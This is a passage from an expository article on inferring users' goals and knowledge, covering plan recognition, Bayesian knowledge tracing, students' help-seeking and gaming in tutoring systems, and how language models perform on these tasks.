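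The network can use what it has learned about a student to interpret an ambiguous step. In another problem, a horizontal force of 5 newtons pulls a 2 kg block across a frictionless table, and the student writes 5 = 2 × a without drawing any forces. This is right if the student considered all three forces on the block and saw that gravity and the table's push cancel out. But a student who thinks that any single force equals mass times acceleration would write the same equation. The equation by itself supports both explanations equally. If earlier work suggests that the student understands Newton's second law, the network favours the correct reasoning, and the tutor doesn't need to make the student draw the forces. (How a tutor arrives at such estimates of knowledge is a subject of its own.)

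### A worked update with two goals

The same kind of calculation applies to the user who pasted =SUM(B2:B13)/12. Suppose an assistant considers two task goals, finding the average over the months so far (A) and finding the average over the whole year (B). Before seeing the formula, the assistant gives A a probability of 0.7 and B 0.3. It then sees that the user divided by 12. A user with goal B would do this with probability 0.6, since there are other ways to get a yearly average.

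If the assistant's model of goal A allows no mistakes, the probability that a user with goal A divides a nine-month total by 12 is 0, so A is ruled out and B becomes certain. Suppose instead that the model allows for people who forget about the blank months, and gives the action a probability of 0.1 under A. Using Bayes' rule, the assistant multiplies each goal's starting probability by the probability of the action under that goal, then divides each product by their sum so that the results add up to 1.

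| | A: months so far | B: whole year |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before the formula | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Probability of dividing by 12 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Product | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Probability after the formula (product ÷ 0.25) | 0.28 | 0.72 |

B is still the better guess, but A remains quite possible. Suppose the user then adds that the result looks too low, which has a probability of 0.6 under A and 0.1 under B. The products are 0.28 × 0.6 = 0.168 and 0.72 × 0.1 = 0.072, which raises A to 0.70 and lowers B to 0.30. The assistant whose model allowed no mistakes gave A a probability of zero, and since zero times anything is zero, it will stay with B whatever the user adds.

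The result depends heavily on the 0.1, which is only an assumption. If more than about 26% of people with goal A were to divide by 12, A would remain the most likely goal even with the formula taken into account. Counts of how often people make a particular mistake, like those in the subtraction catalogues, could replace the assumption with a measurement.

### Software that lets students explore

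Some educational software gives students a problem and lets them do almost anything. *Plan Recognition in Exploratory Domains* (Gal, Reddy and colleagues, 2012) studied TinkerPlots, a statistics program for schools. In one problem, the chance of rain on any day is 75%, and the student has to find the chance that it rains on all of the next four days. A student can build one spinner and draw from it four times, or build four spinners and draw from each once. Either way, the student then runs the model many times and plots the results.

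Their recogniser works on the log of a finished session. It uses recipes that experts wrote for the problem, each of which breaks an activity into smaller ones and eventually into single actions. The recogniser looks for actions in the log that together complete a recipe. These actions don't have to be next to each other, and the recogniser can leave others unexplained, so it can handle false starts and students who switch between activities. This flexibility makes the search large. The recipes for the rain problem alone allow on the order of 130,000 plans.

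On 62 logs from adults and eighth-graders, a fast search that never reconsidered a match was right 76% of the time. A search that reconsidered some matches reached 85%, and an exhaustive search reached 95%. But the recogniser also scored as right if it returned no plan for a student who hadn't solved the problem, and 18 of the 39 logs that Gal and colleagues broke down in detail were of this kind. So the test shows that the recogniser can reconstruct successful solutions from messy logs. It gives little evidence about whether the recogniser could tell what a student who gave up halfway had been trying to do, which is when help would be most useful.

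*Plan Recognition for Exploratory Learning Environments Using Interleaved Temporal Search* (Uzan, Dekel and colleagues, 2015) extended the approach to a simulated chemistry laboratory, where students may repeat an action as often as they like, such as adding a little more of a chemical, or prepare one experiment while waiting for another. The paper's program tends to group actions that happened close together but can still connect actions on either side of an interruption. It interpreted all 28 chemistry logs correctly, whereas an earlier method had missed 10, and it got 62 of 64 TinkerPlots logs right. The expert who judged the results could see the program's interpretation, which is an easier test than matching one the expert had written independently. The program was also slow, averaging nearly a minute a log on one problem, and it too ran only after the session ended. Uzan and colleagues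 considered the Andes approach unworkable for such software because the number of possible plans grows exponentially.

In *Leveraging Student Goal Setting for Real-Time Plan Recognition in Game-Based Learning*, Goslen, Carpenter and colleagues tried to infer goals while students were still working. Their game, *Crystal Island*, has students investigate a disease outbreak. A planning tool let 144 middle-school students choose their goals and intended actions from a set of blocks, and change them later. The researchers trained models to predict these choices from what the students did next. Each predicted goal was one of only five broad categories, such as collecting data or forming a diagnosis.

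The best model scored 0.42 for goals, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong and missed predictions and gives every category equal weight. Always predicting the most common goal scored 0.15. For plans, the best score was 0.43 against 0.14, but that model predicted every type of plan whatever the student was doing, so a tutor couldn't use it to choose a hint. These scores aren't comparable with the percentages for TinkerPlots, because the tasks and measures differ, but they suggest that the problem is much harder while the student is still working.

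### Four ways to infer the wrong goal

The true goal may be missing from the list. All three errors that Gal and colleagues' exhaustive search made came from recipes nobody had written. A probabilistic program gets no warning of this, because it always divides 100% among the goals it has. Suppose the spreadsheet user wants to spread the sales so far over twelve equal payments. If the assistant had given this goal a starting probability of 0.1, split the other 0.9 between A and B in the same proportion as before, and assumed a 90% chance that such a user divides by 12, the new goal would have come out at about 29%, A at 20% and B at 51%. Without this goal on the list, B comes out at a confident-looking 72%. PROUST's silence and the "guessed or copied" option in the Andes network both partly protect against this.

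A recogniser may also assume that the user is rational, meaning that every action is a sensible step towards the goal. Early plan-recognition research generally assumed this, and also that the user had a single overall plan that agreed with the program's own knowledge. The zero in the two-goal example is an extreme case of assuming rationality.

A program can also settle on an answer too soon, even when the right goal is on its list and it allows for mistakes. In one TinkerPlots problem, students had to model the fact that people who wear seat belts are less likely to get hurt in an accident. Some entered the wrong probabilities, noticed, and corrected them. The fast search tended to match the wrong version first and could not go back to use the corrected one. It got 42% of the seat-belt logs right, compared with 75% for the exhaustive search.

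Finally, a recogniser may treat exploratory actions as steps towards a goal. The adults who used TinkerPlots took an average of 35 actions per session, about 15 of which were unrelated to the solution. Opening a menu to see what is in it reveals very little about a person's goal. Changed goals cause a similar problem. In *Crystal Island*, if a student dropped a goal without updating the planning tool, the researchers' method kept treating every action as a step towards the old goal. Students used the tool less as the game went on, so the recorded goals probably became less reliable.

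### Language models as observers

Language models don't need hand-written recipes, and they can suggest goals that no designer thought of. Tests from 2025 and 2026 had mixed results on whether the models use evidence well.

In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) gave models some of the actions from a plan and a list of possible goals, about 14 on average. In one set of problems, the actions move lettered blocks and each goal is a different final arrangement. They compared the models with a conventional algorithm that counts how many of the actions required on every route to a goal have appeared. An answer counted as correct if the model ranked the true goal first or tied for first.

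| | 10% of actions seen | 30% seen | All actions seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional algorithm | 45% | 59% | 99% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67% | 69% | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 37% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 32% | 45% |

GPT-OSS, a small open model, looks better than the conventional algorithm when little evidence is available, partly because it named more possible goals. With 10% of the plan available, it named nearly five goals per problem on average, compared with just over one for the algorithm. After accounting for this difference, the algorithm was more precise. GPT-4o did no better when given the whole plan than when given a tenth of it. A fourth model, Qwen 3.5-9B, often returned nothing.

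GPT-5.4's dip at 30% is an example of early commitment. With more evidence, it cut its list from 4.6 goals to 2.0 and dropped the true goal more often. In one problem, it had correctly narrowed the list to four candidates, including the true goal, and then chose a single wrong one. GPT-OSS wrote six to nine times as much text per problem as GPT-5.4, so the amount of working each model did may explain some of the gap between them, but not all of it, because Qwen wrote even more. OpenAI has released stronger models since this test, so these scores don't show the limit of what an assistant can do today.

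Gusmão and colleagues left out mistaken actions, so their test can't show how the models would handle a user who makes errors. Its results on incomplete plans do offer a hint. The prompt didn't mention that some actions were missing, and Qwen sometimes labeled a sequence impossible and gave no answer because one action couldn't legally follow another. GPT-OSS once gave every goal the same score for a similar reason. Both responses resemble the zero in the two-goal example, where something the model doesn't allow for makes the evidence useless or misleading. An assistant that sees only some of a user's edits will often encounter such gaps.

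*Act2Intention* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested models on real phone use, which is less tidy. It used logs from 90 people who had written short statements of what they were doing, such as ordering a latte without ice through a particular app. A model had to divide a stream of taps and swipes into separate intentions and describe each one. Models without special training found the right divisions between 5% and 69% of the time, and most were below 25%. Four small models trained on this kind of data reached 97% to 100%.

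Their descriptions were much weaker. On a scale where 1 means two descriptions have the same meaning, the trained models scored 0.47 to 0.50 against the users' own statements, and the untrained models scored 0.11 to 0.32. Near-perfect division is also easier than it sounds, because the phone asked people for a statement when they switched apps, so a model could do well by learning to divide the stream at those points. The trained models had also seen earlier activity from the same people. The commercial models in the comparison, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were old by 2026, so the untrained scores probably understate what current models can do.

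Inferring a goal is much easier with a list of options. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) describes a test built from 3,477 recordings of 348 people, in which a model has to infer the goal of someone wearing a recording device. Choosing from several options, people were right 93% of the time and the best model 84%. Without options, models produced a relevant goal only 55% of the time. The two model figures aren't strictly comparable because multiple choice allows lucky guesses, but an assistant normally has to work without the options. Language models have reduced the missing-goal problem because they can propose new goals, but they haven't removed it.

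There is less evidence on exploration. *FC-MIR* (2025) notes that people's real activity on a phone contains many redundant or ineffective actions, while an existing dataset for inferring intent consists mainly of single, completed tasks. A model could do well on such data and still mistake idle browsing for a plan. GPT-OSS made a related error with the blocks when it mistook an intermediate arrangement for the final goal.

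Some goals can't be told apart even with a complete record of what the user did. *Small Models, Big Results* (2025) gives the example of someone who might have picked a flight for its price or its departure time. If the cheapest flight also leaves at the time the user wants, the taps are the same either way. An assistant that later has to rebook the trip needs to know which reason it was. It might be able to tell from the flights the user looked at and rejected, if it saw them, but otherwise it has to ask.

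## Estimating what the user already knows

Suppose the assistant knows that the user who pasted =SUM(B2:B13)/12 wants the average over the months so far. Its reply should still depend on how much the user already knows. An accountant who builds such sheets every week and overlooked three blank cells only needs to be told that the divisor should be 9. A beginner may need an explanation of how blank cells affect the result. A tutoring system can choose between these replies using the estimates in its student model.

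### Knowledge tracing

Corbett, McLaughlin and Scarpinatto (2000), in *Modeling Student Knowledge*, set out the method behind the Cognitive Tutors' estimates. Knowledge tracing, or Bayesian knowledge tracing in full, treats each skill as something the student either knows or doesn't. The tutor can't observe which is true, so it keeps a probability, L, that the student knows the skill. It needs four numbers per skill, which its designers work out beforehand from the records of earlier students:

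- *Initial knowledge* is the probability that a student knows the skill before the first attempt, and so the starting value of L.
- *Learning* (T) is the probability that a student who doesn't know the skill picks it up at any one attempt.
- *Guess* (G) is the probability that a student who doesn't know the skill gets the step right anyway.
- *Slip* (S) is the probability that a student who knows the skill gets the step wrong.

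After each attempt, the tutor uses Bayes' rule to update L based on the answer. It then raises L a little, because the student may have learned something from the attempt.

| | New value of L |
|---|---|
| After a correct answer | L(1 − S) ÷ [L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G] |
| After a wrong answer | LS ÷ [LS + (1 − L)(1 − G)] |
| Learning step, after either | L + (1 − L)T |

Suppose the guess rate is 0.2, the slip rate is 0.1, and the estimated probability of knowing a skill is 0.9 for the accountant and 0.4 for the beginner. Both get a step wrong. The probability that the accountant knew the skill and slipped is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the probability that the accountant didn't know it and failed to guess is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The accountant's estimate therefore falls to 0.09 ÷ 0.17, or about 0.53. For the beginner, these probabilities are 0.04 and 0.48, so the estimate falls to 0.04 ÷ 0.52, or about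 0.08.

| | Accountant | Beginner |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attempt | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| After a wrong answer | 0.53 | 0.08 |
| After the learning step | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| If the answer had been right (both steps) | 0.98 | 0.79 |

The accountant's error may well be a slip, while the beginner's probably comes from a gap in knowledge. A second error in a row would lower the estimate of the accountant's knowledge from 0.60 to 0.28, and an explanation would then start to look worthwhile for the accountant too.

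The Cognitive Tutors keep giving students problems until L reaches 0.95 for every skill in a section. Corbett and colleagues report a trial of this rule with 25 students learning the programming language Lisp. The students did 38 required problems and an average of 29 more that the tutor added based on its estimates. On the tests, 56% of them scored at least 90%, compared with 24% of a group that did only the required problems. The extra practice accounts for much of that difference, but the estimates determined which students got it and on which skills.

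### Where the assumptions fail

The method depends on identifying which skill each step uses, and it works best when each step uses only one. If a step takes two skills, a wrong answer doesn't reveal which of them is missing. Designers can also mistake two skills for one. In an algebra tutor, students wrote formulas for the height of an object thrown upwards, and their error rate fell over the first three problems and then jumped on the fourth. Corbett and colleagues traced the jump to a constant term, which the first three formulas lacked and the next three had. A student whom the tutor credited with "writing the formula" might therefore have learned only the easier kind. *Supercharging BKT with Multidimensional Generalizable IRT and Skill Discovery* presents a version that works out the skills from the data. On one real dataset, it was as accurate as the standard model with experts' skill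 labels.

The standard model also leaves out forgetting. A wrong answer can lower L, but only by making it more likely that the student never knew the skill. With the numbers above, if a student starts at 0.4, gets ten steps right and then gets six wrong, the estimate is still 0.99. That would be far too high if the six errors came after a summer holiday. *How deep is knowledge tracing?* (2016) adds a probability F of losing a skill, which applies once for every exercise the student does, including exercises on other skills. If F is 5%, a student who returns to a skill after ten other exercises has a 43% chance of having lost it.

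Even without forgetting, the estimates tend to be too high. In the Lisp trial the model predicted average test scores five to eight percentage points above the real ones. Follow-up studies found the biggest overestimates among students with the weakest factual knowledge of Lisp. Corbett and colleagues think some of these students had learned rules that worked only inside the tutor, such as choosing whichever operator the on-screen progress display had not yet ticked off. An assistant could similarly overestimate what a user knows when the user adapts a formula the assistant wrote ten minutes earlier.

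The four numbers can be hard to interpret. Beck and Chang (2007), in *Identifiability*, gave three sets that predict the same average success rate at every attempt, all with a learning rate of 0.1 and a slip rate of 0.05. In the first, 56% of students know the skill at the start and the guess rate is 0. In the second, 36% know it and the guess rate is 0.30, and in the third, 1% know it and the guess rate is 0.53. By Beck and Chang's count, students need 24 attempts to master the skill under the first set and 32 under the third, so a tutor's decisions would depend on which set its software found.

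van de Sande (2013), in *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing Model*, showed that this ambiguity comes from averaging over students. Consider only those who got their first attempt right. The three versions predict that 95%, 74% and 58% of them will also get the second right, and a tutor's records can settle which is closest. Doroudi and Brunskill (2017), in *The Misidentified Identifiability Problem of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, agree that the model is identifiable under mild conditions. They locate the real trouble elsewhere: the numbers that best fit the data may contradict their own names.

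In the simulations in *Fairer but Not Fair Enough* (Doroudi and Brunskill, 2019), for example, students learned a skill gradually instead of switching from not knowing it to knowing it. The model that best fit their answers had a slip rate of 0.41, which would mean that people who know a skill answer incorrectly 41% of the time. A tutor using that model judged that slow learners had mastered the skill when they had a 49% chance of answering correctly.

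In the same simulations, half the students had a learning rate of 0.05 and half had 0.3, and a single model fitted to all of them estimated the rate at about 0.1. That model passed 5.5% of the slow learners before they had learned the skill, compared with 0.3% of the fast ones. The popular rule of passing anyone who gets three answers in a row right did worse, passing 10.3% of slow learners and 0.9% of fast ones too early. Because the students were simulated, the exact percentages matter less than the fact that both methods passed more of the slow learners too early, and those are the students who need the most practice.

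Finally, the model cannot represent a student who practises and never learns. With a learning rate of 0.15, 96% of students who start with no knowledge should have the skill after 20 attempts. The model assumes a chance of learning after wrong answers too, so its estimate for a student who gets everything wrong levels off at 0.17. Researchers call practice without progress *wheel spinning*. *Early Detection of Wheel Spinning* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2019) compared two definitions of it on records from algebra and geometry tutors. The first, failing to get three answers in a row right within ten attempts, applied to between 0.6% and 10% of cases, where a case is one student working on one skill. The second, based on whether the model's predictions had stopped changing, applied to between 2% and 24%. In every dataset, at most 42% of the cases that met either definition met both.

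Early warning is still possible. In one of their tests, the share of correct answers after four steps identified 77% of the students who would later meet the second definition, and 93.5% of its alarms were right. That definition is computed from right and wrong answers, which makes the prediction easier. A user who brings an AI assistant the same kind of broken formula for the fourth time probably won't benefit from the same explanation again.

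### One attempt instead of twenty

The starting estimate matters less as the record of attempts grows, but it matters a lot when there is only one attempt. The accountant and the beginner made the same error, and the resulting estimates of 0.53 and 0.08 differed only because the starting estimates did. A tutor can start from the average of earlier classes, but an assistant has to infer its starting estimate from whatever the user has happened to reveal.

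Vocabulary is usually a weak clue, and it should generally count for less than what people do with a formula. Suppose 60% of people who understand how blank cells affect an average would use a word like "divisor", and 30% of people who don't. Hearing the word raises the estimated probability that a user understands from 0.5 to 0.67. One wrong answer then lowers it to 0.20, because at the guess and slip rates used above, a wrong answer is eight times as likely from someone who lacks the skill.

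An assistant can learn more from the kind of error a user makes than from the fact that they made one. Knowledge tracing applies the same slip rate to every wrong answer, but some mistakes are much easier to make by accident than others. If the user types =AVERGE(B2:B13), the misspelling is about equally likely from an accountant and a beginner, so the estimate should hardly move. If the user types =B2+B3+B4/3 to average three months, the formula divides only the last month. If 2% of people who know the order of operations would leave out the brackets, and 30% of those who don't, an estimated 0.6 probability that the user knows it falls to 0.09. Nobody has measured these rates for spreadsheets, but a rough guess is better than treating a typing error and a conceptual one alike.

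When an assistant can see the user's work in progress, the edits also help. *Modeling Student Learning with 3.8 Million Program Traces* (2025) trained language models on the successive versions of programs that students wrote on a free coding site. The researchers could predict habits, such as how often a student backtracked, from what the models had learned about that student. Models trained on these edit histories also captured the variety of student behaviour better than models trained only on finished programs.

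There is little evidence yet on how well earlier conversations reveal what a user knows, though they seem the obvious substitute for a semester of homework. Watanabe and Ishimaru (2026), in *Can AI Guess What You Know?*, gave seven language models a company's Slack messages and compared their estimates of 27 people's knowledge with the people's own ratings. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was off by 21 points out of 100 on average, and the GPT models did noticeably worse. If the ratings were spread evenly from 0 to 100, answering 50 every time would be off by only 25 on average. More messages barely improved the estimates, although the number per person ranged from three to more than 10,000. People also misjudge their own knowledge, so some of the error may come from the ratings. Still, most of a long chat history does not show someone attempting things and getting them right or wrong.

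### Language models against knowledge tracing

The better method depends on the kind of evidence. In *Problems With Large Language Models for Learner Modelling*, Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues (2025) used about 450,000 answers from a school mathematics platform to test how well models predict whether a student's next answer will be right. They scored each model by AUC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen right answer as more likely to be right than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing scores 0.5. Deep knowledge tracing, which uses a small neural network, scored 0.83. The language model Llama 3 8B scored 0.69 without further training and 0.77 after nearly 198 hours of training on the same data.

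The language model's estimates also sometimes moved the wrong way, falling after a correct answer or rising after an error. Even after training, it made more mistakes than deep knowledge tracing near the start of a student's record, and an assistant is nearly always at that early stage with a user. But the prompt listed only quiz numbers, skill names and results, without the questions or anything the student had written, and the model tested, Llama 3 8B, is small and far less capable than current assistants.

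The ranking reverses in conversation. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) points out that knowledge tracing assumes a stream of scored answers, whereas in a conversation the evidence is in ordinary sentences. *Exploring Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues using LLMs* (2024) dealt with this by having GPT-4o mark each student turn as right or wrong and label the skills involved, which turns the dialogue into something like a test.

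*Interpretable Difficulty-Aware Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues* (Huang, Scarlatos and colleagues, 2026) built on this method by estimating the student's ability and the difficulty of the tutor's next question separately. The predicted chance of success depends on the gap between the two, so a student can fail a harder question without having become less able.

| AUC | Real pupils with human tutors | Simulated pupils with human tutors |
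|---|---|---|
| Five conventional neural models | 0.52–0.56 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Earlier trained language model | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Huang and colleagues' model | 0.65 | 0.77 |

The conventional models were given only skill labels and results, so on real dialogues they did little better than chance. The language models had access to what the pupil wrote, but 0.65 is still a modest score, and it came from a model trained on more than a thousand similar dialogues about school mathematics. The higher scores come from dialogues in which GPT-3.5 played the pupil, and its mistakes may be more regular than a child's. In 2024 no large open dataset linked a pupil's dialogues together, so nobody could test whether the estimates improve over several conversations with the same pupil.

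### Mistaking style for knowledge

An assistant often has to form its first estimate of a user's expertise from one message. Cao and Huang (2026), in *Clarify User Expertise*, had GPT-4o judge the asker's expertise five times for each question, choosing among five levels from novice to expert or answering "unknown". On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 100 is perfect agreement, its judgments scored 41 on one set of questions and 31 on another. Taking a majority vote over several attempts raised the scores to 85 and 75, but greater consistency doesn't show that the judgments were right. The questions came from examinations, so they had no real asker whose level could be judged correctly. "Unknown" was arguably the best answer, and GPT-4o gave it 28% of the time on the first set and 83% on the second.

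A user's writing style can make them seem more or less knowledgeable than they are. Cao and Huang note that anyone can paste a question full of jargon from the web, and that a doctoral student in computer science may use the words "quantum computing" while being a novice in physics. An accountant typing "fix this" on a phone looks like a beginner, and a fluent programmer writing in a third language may make grammatical mistakes that have nothing to do with code. *RecQuest* (2025), which tested models on conversations with a recommendation system, found that signs of expertise were rarely explicit in a single message and tended to be spread over several. The most accurate model was right 52% of the time, partly because it labelled so many people intermediate, which made it worse at recognising novices and experts.

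An assistant can learn more by asking the user a question about the subject than by rereading their message. Cao and Huang's program asks what the user knows and how they reason about the problem, and an average of 1.2 rounds of questions nearly tripled the accuracy of its estimates. It learned what to ask by practising on simulated users, some of which were programmed to refuse badly phrased questions. Asking the spreadsheet user what they expect AVERAGE to do with a blank cell would test the relevant knowledge directly, whereas asking whether they are "good at Excel" would mostly get another self-rating.

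## Reading requests for help as evidence of intent

Logs from tutoring systems give little support for assuming that a student who asks for a hint doesn't know what to do, or that one who doesn't ask is doing fine. Knowledge tracing usually counts a hint request as a failed step, which relies on the first assumption, and an assistant can easily make both about its users.

Vincent Aleven and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon studied how students used hints in the Geometry Cognitive Tutor. Students spent less than one second on 68% of the hint levels before the last one, too little time to read a sentence. After three errors on the same step, when a hint would probably have been useful, they asked for one only 34% of the time.

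A rough calculation shows that a request for help is only weak evidence that a student needs it. Suppose a student needs help on half of all steps, and asks for it on 34% of those steps and 20% of the rest. (The 20% is a guess.) A request then raises the probability that the student needs help from 50% to 63%, and not asking lowers it only to 45%.

### Help abuse, help avoidance and gaming

*Help abuse* is using help in a way that avoids thinking. LearnLab's glossary describes one form, in which the student presses "next" too fast to read the hints, stops at the bottom-out hint, studies it for a while and then enters the answer it gives. *Help avoidance* is the opposite problem, not asking for help when it would be useful.

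*Gaming the system* is a broader term than help abuse. *Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols* (Zhang, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) defines it as trying to succeed by exploiting the software's features instead of thinking through the material. It includes systematic guessing, such as typing 1, 2, 3... until the answer box turns green. Researchers noticed such behaviour in the 1970s but only gave it this name in 2004.

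The measured rate of help abuse depends on how researchers count actions. In one unit of the geometry tutor, Aleven's group classed 36% of students' actions as help abuse. In that count, a student who clicks through four hints in two seconds has taken four actions. If each burst of rapid clicks counts as one action, the figure drops to 14%.

How to read a help request also depends on the subject. In *Unproductive Help-seeking in Programming*, Marwan, Dombe and Price (2020) analyzed the logs of 50 students who did two programming assignments with a hint button available. They found three kinds of abuse: asking for a hint before trying anything, following a rapid series of hints (five in a minute, for example), and turning to hints after making good progress alone. They didn't count every rapid series as abuse, because a program can be written in many ways and a student may have to look through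 several hints to find one that fits their own code. A student who views five hints and follows only one is probably searching for a fit, while following all five means relying on the hints to get the program written.

Researchers also disagree about students who ask for help before they have tried anything. Aleven's group accepted that such a request can be legitimate when a student has no idea where to start. Marwan and colleagues counted such requests as abuse, arguing that these students need fuller help, such as an example, than a hint about a single edit can provide.

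Help avoidance is harder to interpret because there is no request to examine. One student in the same logs built a spiral out of 40 separate blocks, with no loops or variables, and never asked for a hint. Others asked early, stopped, and then handed in incorrect programs. Marwan and colleagues couldn't tell why from the logs. Earlier interviews and laboratory work suggest that some students want to be independent, some don't notice the hint button, and some have stopped trusting the hints.

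### How detectors find gaming

*Measuring the Impact of Student Gaming Behaviors on Learner Modeling* (2025) divides gaming detectors into those that use rules written by experts, those that learn from labelled examples, and those that combine the two. It notes that detectors still perform inconsistently on new groups of students.

People produce the labelled examples by reading logs. Zhang and colleagues cut the records of a chemistry tutor into clips of eight actions, each with its time, and two researchers judged whether each clip showed gaming. Their agreement was 0.86, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They marked 39 of 117 clips as gaming. A detector trained on such labels learns to imitate the researchers, who could see what the student clicked and how quickly, but not why.

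Zhang and colleagues also had recordings of the students thinking aloud, and found that students often said more while gaming than at other times. They were more likely to be processing information or noticing an error, and less likely to be planning. The study had only ten students, nearly all undergraduates, so this is an early result. But it suggests that a student who games may still be thinking, and may be working hard to get past a step without a plan for solving it.

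A tutor's design can also lead students to game the system. An earlier study found that features of the tutor, such as abstract hints and badly designed toolbars, accounted for up to 56% of the variation in gaming, more than five times as much as students' traits did. If the first three hints are too vague to act on, it is sensible for a student to skip to the fourth.

### Skipping to the answer in order to study it

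Some students who skip to the answer may want to learn from it. In *A Response Time Model for Bottom-Out Hints as Worked Examples* (2008), Shih, Koedinger and Scheines build on research showing that people can learn well from solved problems if they explain the solution to themselves. The geometry tutor they studied didn't offer solved examples, and the closest substitute was the bottom-out hint, the last in a series, which gives the answer. The quickest way to reach it was to click through the earlier hints, which most detectors would flag as abuse.

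Shih and colleagues didn't try to infer why a student wanted the last hint. They estimated how long the student spent thinking about it, both before and after typing the answer. The log doesn't record either time directly. The tutor knows when the hint appeared and when the answer arrived, but that interval includes typing. Any reflection afterwards gets mixed into the time for the next step. The estimate therefore takes two subtractions:

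1. Take the student's typical time between a bottom-out hint and the correct answer, and subtract the time it takes to type an answer. The student's fastest answer, usually about a second, serves as the typing time. The remainder is thinking before the answer.
2. Take the student's typical time on the step after one of these hints, and subtract the typical time on a step that follows one done without such a hint. The difference is reflection after the answer.

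"Typical" means the median, so that a student who leaves the room for 25 minutes doesn't distort the result. Suppose two students click through the early hints equally fast:

| Seconds | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
| From bottom-out hint to answer | 9 | 3 |
| Minus typing time | 1 | 1 |
| Thinking before the answer | 8 | 2 |
| Next step, after a bottom-out hint | 14 | 10 |
| Minus next step, after no such hint | 10 | 10 |
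| Reflection after the answer | 4 | 0 |
| Estimated time thinking about the hint | 12 | 2 |

A rule that looks only at the clicking treats these students alike. The estimate suggests that A studied the answer and B copied it.

The researchers tested the measure on students in an earlier experiment. In the control group, 18 students had enough bottom-out hints to analyse. Their estimated thinking time correlated with their post-test scores (0.53) and with their improvement, adjusted for the starting score (0.48). It had almost no correlation with their pre-test scores (0.04), so the measure didn't just reflect how much geometry they already knew. Total time in the tutor predicted improvement less well (0.23).

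The other group had to name the theorem behind each correct answer, and the researchers could time that step as a more direct measure of reflection. Among these 19 students, the correlation with improvement was 0.41. Having to give reasons did not increase the time students spent on bottom-out hints overall, but those who came to spend longer on them tended to improve more.

The samples are very small. By the usual approximation, a correlation of 0.48 among 18 students is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.77. There is also contrary evidence. Mathews and colleagues (2008) found that students who relied heavily on the most revealing help tended to learn less. Baker, Gowda and Corbett (2011), in *Towards predicting future transfer of learning*, studied 71 genetics students and tried a related measure, how often a student paused for a long time after a hint and then got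 the next action right. Their final model did not include it, because it either predicted nothing by itself or added nothing to the measures already there.

These findings could all be true, since heavy users of bottom-out hints may learn less on average even if those who study the hints learn more than those who don't. Shih and colleagues also point out that their estimate describes a student over many hints and can't yet be used to decide what a tutor should do at a particular moment. The estimate also measures what the student did with the answer, whatever the reason for asking. A student might click through the hints just to finish, then get curious about the number in the last hint and spend twelve seconds working out where it came from.

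### Teaching students to ask better

Aleven, Ido Roll and their colleagues built the Help Tutor to correct how students ask for help, as a tutor would correct their algebra. It ran alongside the Geometry Cognitive Tutor and applied model tracing to help-seeking, with about 80 rules for good and bad ways of using help. It treated clicking through hints as an error, along with asking for a hint on a step the student seemed skilled enough to try. The rules used the knowledge-tracing estimate of the student's mastery of the relevant skill.

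The Help Tutor changed how students used hints, and the change lasted after its messages stopped. But the students did not learn more geometry as a result. Better habits may need more time to improve learning than the studies allowed, or the rules for when a student should ask for help may have been partly wrong.

Roll, Baker and colleagues (2014), in *On the Benefits of Seeking (and Avoiding) Help in Online Problem-Solving Environments*, found some support for the second explanation. They followed 38 high-school students who used the geometry tutor for two months, and sorted the steps into three bands by each student's estimated skill. They then compared what a student did on a step with how the same student did on later steps that needed the same skill. For example, if a student asks for a hint on a step about the area of a circle and makes three failed attempts on one about the angles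 of a triangle, the measure compares how that student does on the next few steps of each kind. Because the comparison can be made within one student, it doesn't confuse the effect of asking with differences in ability between students.

Roll and colleagues found that asking for help on challenging steps was associated with better later performance, and overusing help with worse. On steps where the student had little skill, though, failing repeatedly without help was associated with better later performance than asking for it. Most theories of help-seeking recommend asking for help on such steps. Roll and colleagues suggest that novices may have to try a problem before they can make sense of an explanation.

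This was an observational study, so other explanations are possible. A student who tries three times before asking for help may already partly understand the step in a way the knowledge estimate missed, and would then have done better later even without asking. Comparing students with themselves doesn't remove that problem, because the partial understanding is specific to that step.

Baker and colleagues' genetics study seems to contradict the finding. They measured help avoidance as the share of a student's actions in which the tutor estimated a less than 60% chance that the student knew the skill, and the student answered wrong on the first attempt without asking for help. Students who did this more often scored lower on a later test with unfamiliar kinds of problem. The correlation was about −0.36, roughly as strong as the one between those scores and the tutor's knowledge estimates.

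The two studies measured different things, however. Baker and colleagues compared students with one another on a test after the tutoring. Their definition of "avoidance" also requires an error, so students who get more steps wrong will tend to score higher on it even if their help-seeking is no worse. The 60% threshold also includes many steps on which the student has a fair amount of skill, and on those steps Roll and colleagues' results don't necessarily favour struggling alone. Neither study gives an assistant a good reason to interrupt every user who fails without asking for help, or to leave every such user alone.

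### How people ask language models for help

Users can ask an AI assistant for anything, whereas a tutor's hint button allows only one kind of request. Studies of students' chats from 2025 and 2026 show that this freedom makes users' intentions only somewhat clearer.

Students most often ask for help with something that has just gone wrong. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Help-Seeking Trajectories in Programming Education from an SRL-Informed Perspective*, classified 1,290 prompts that 71 beginners at a Japanese university sent to GPT-4o during Python exercises. In 34% of the prompts, students shared an error message and asked what it meant, and in another 21% they shared broken code and asked for a correction. Only 13% asked about a concept, and fewer than 2% asked about code that already worked. The sample excludes students who sent fewer than five prompts, and they may have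 asked differently.

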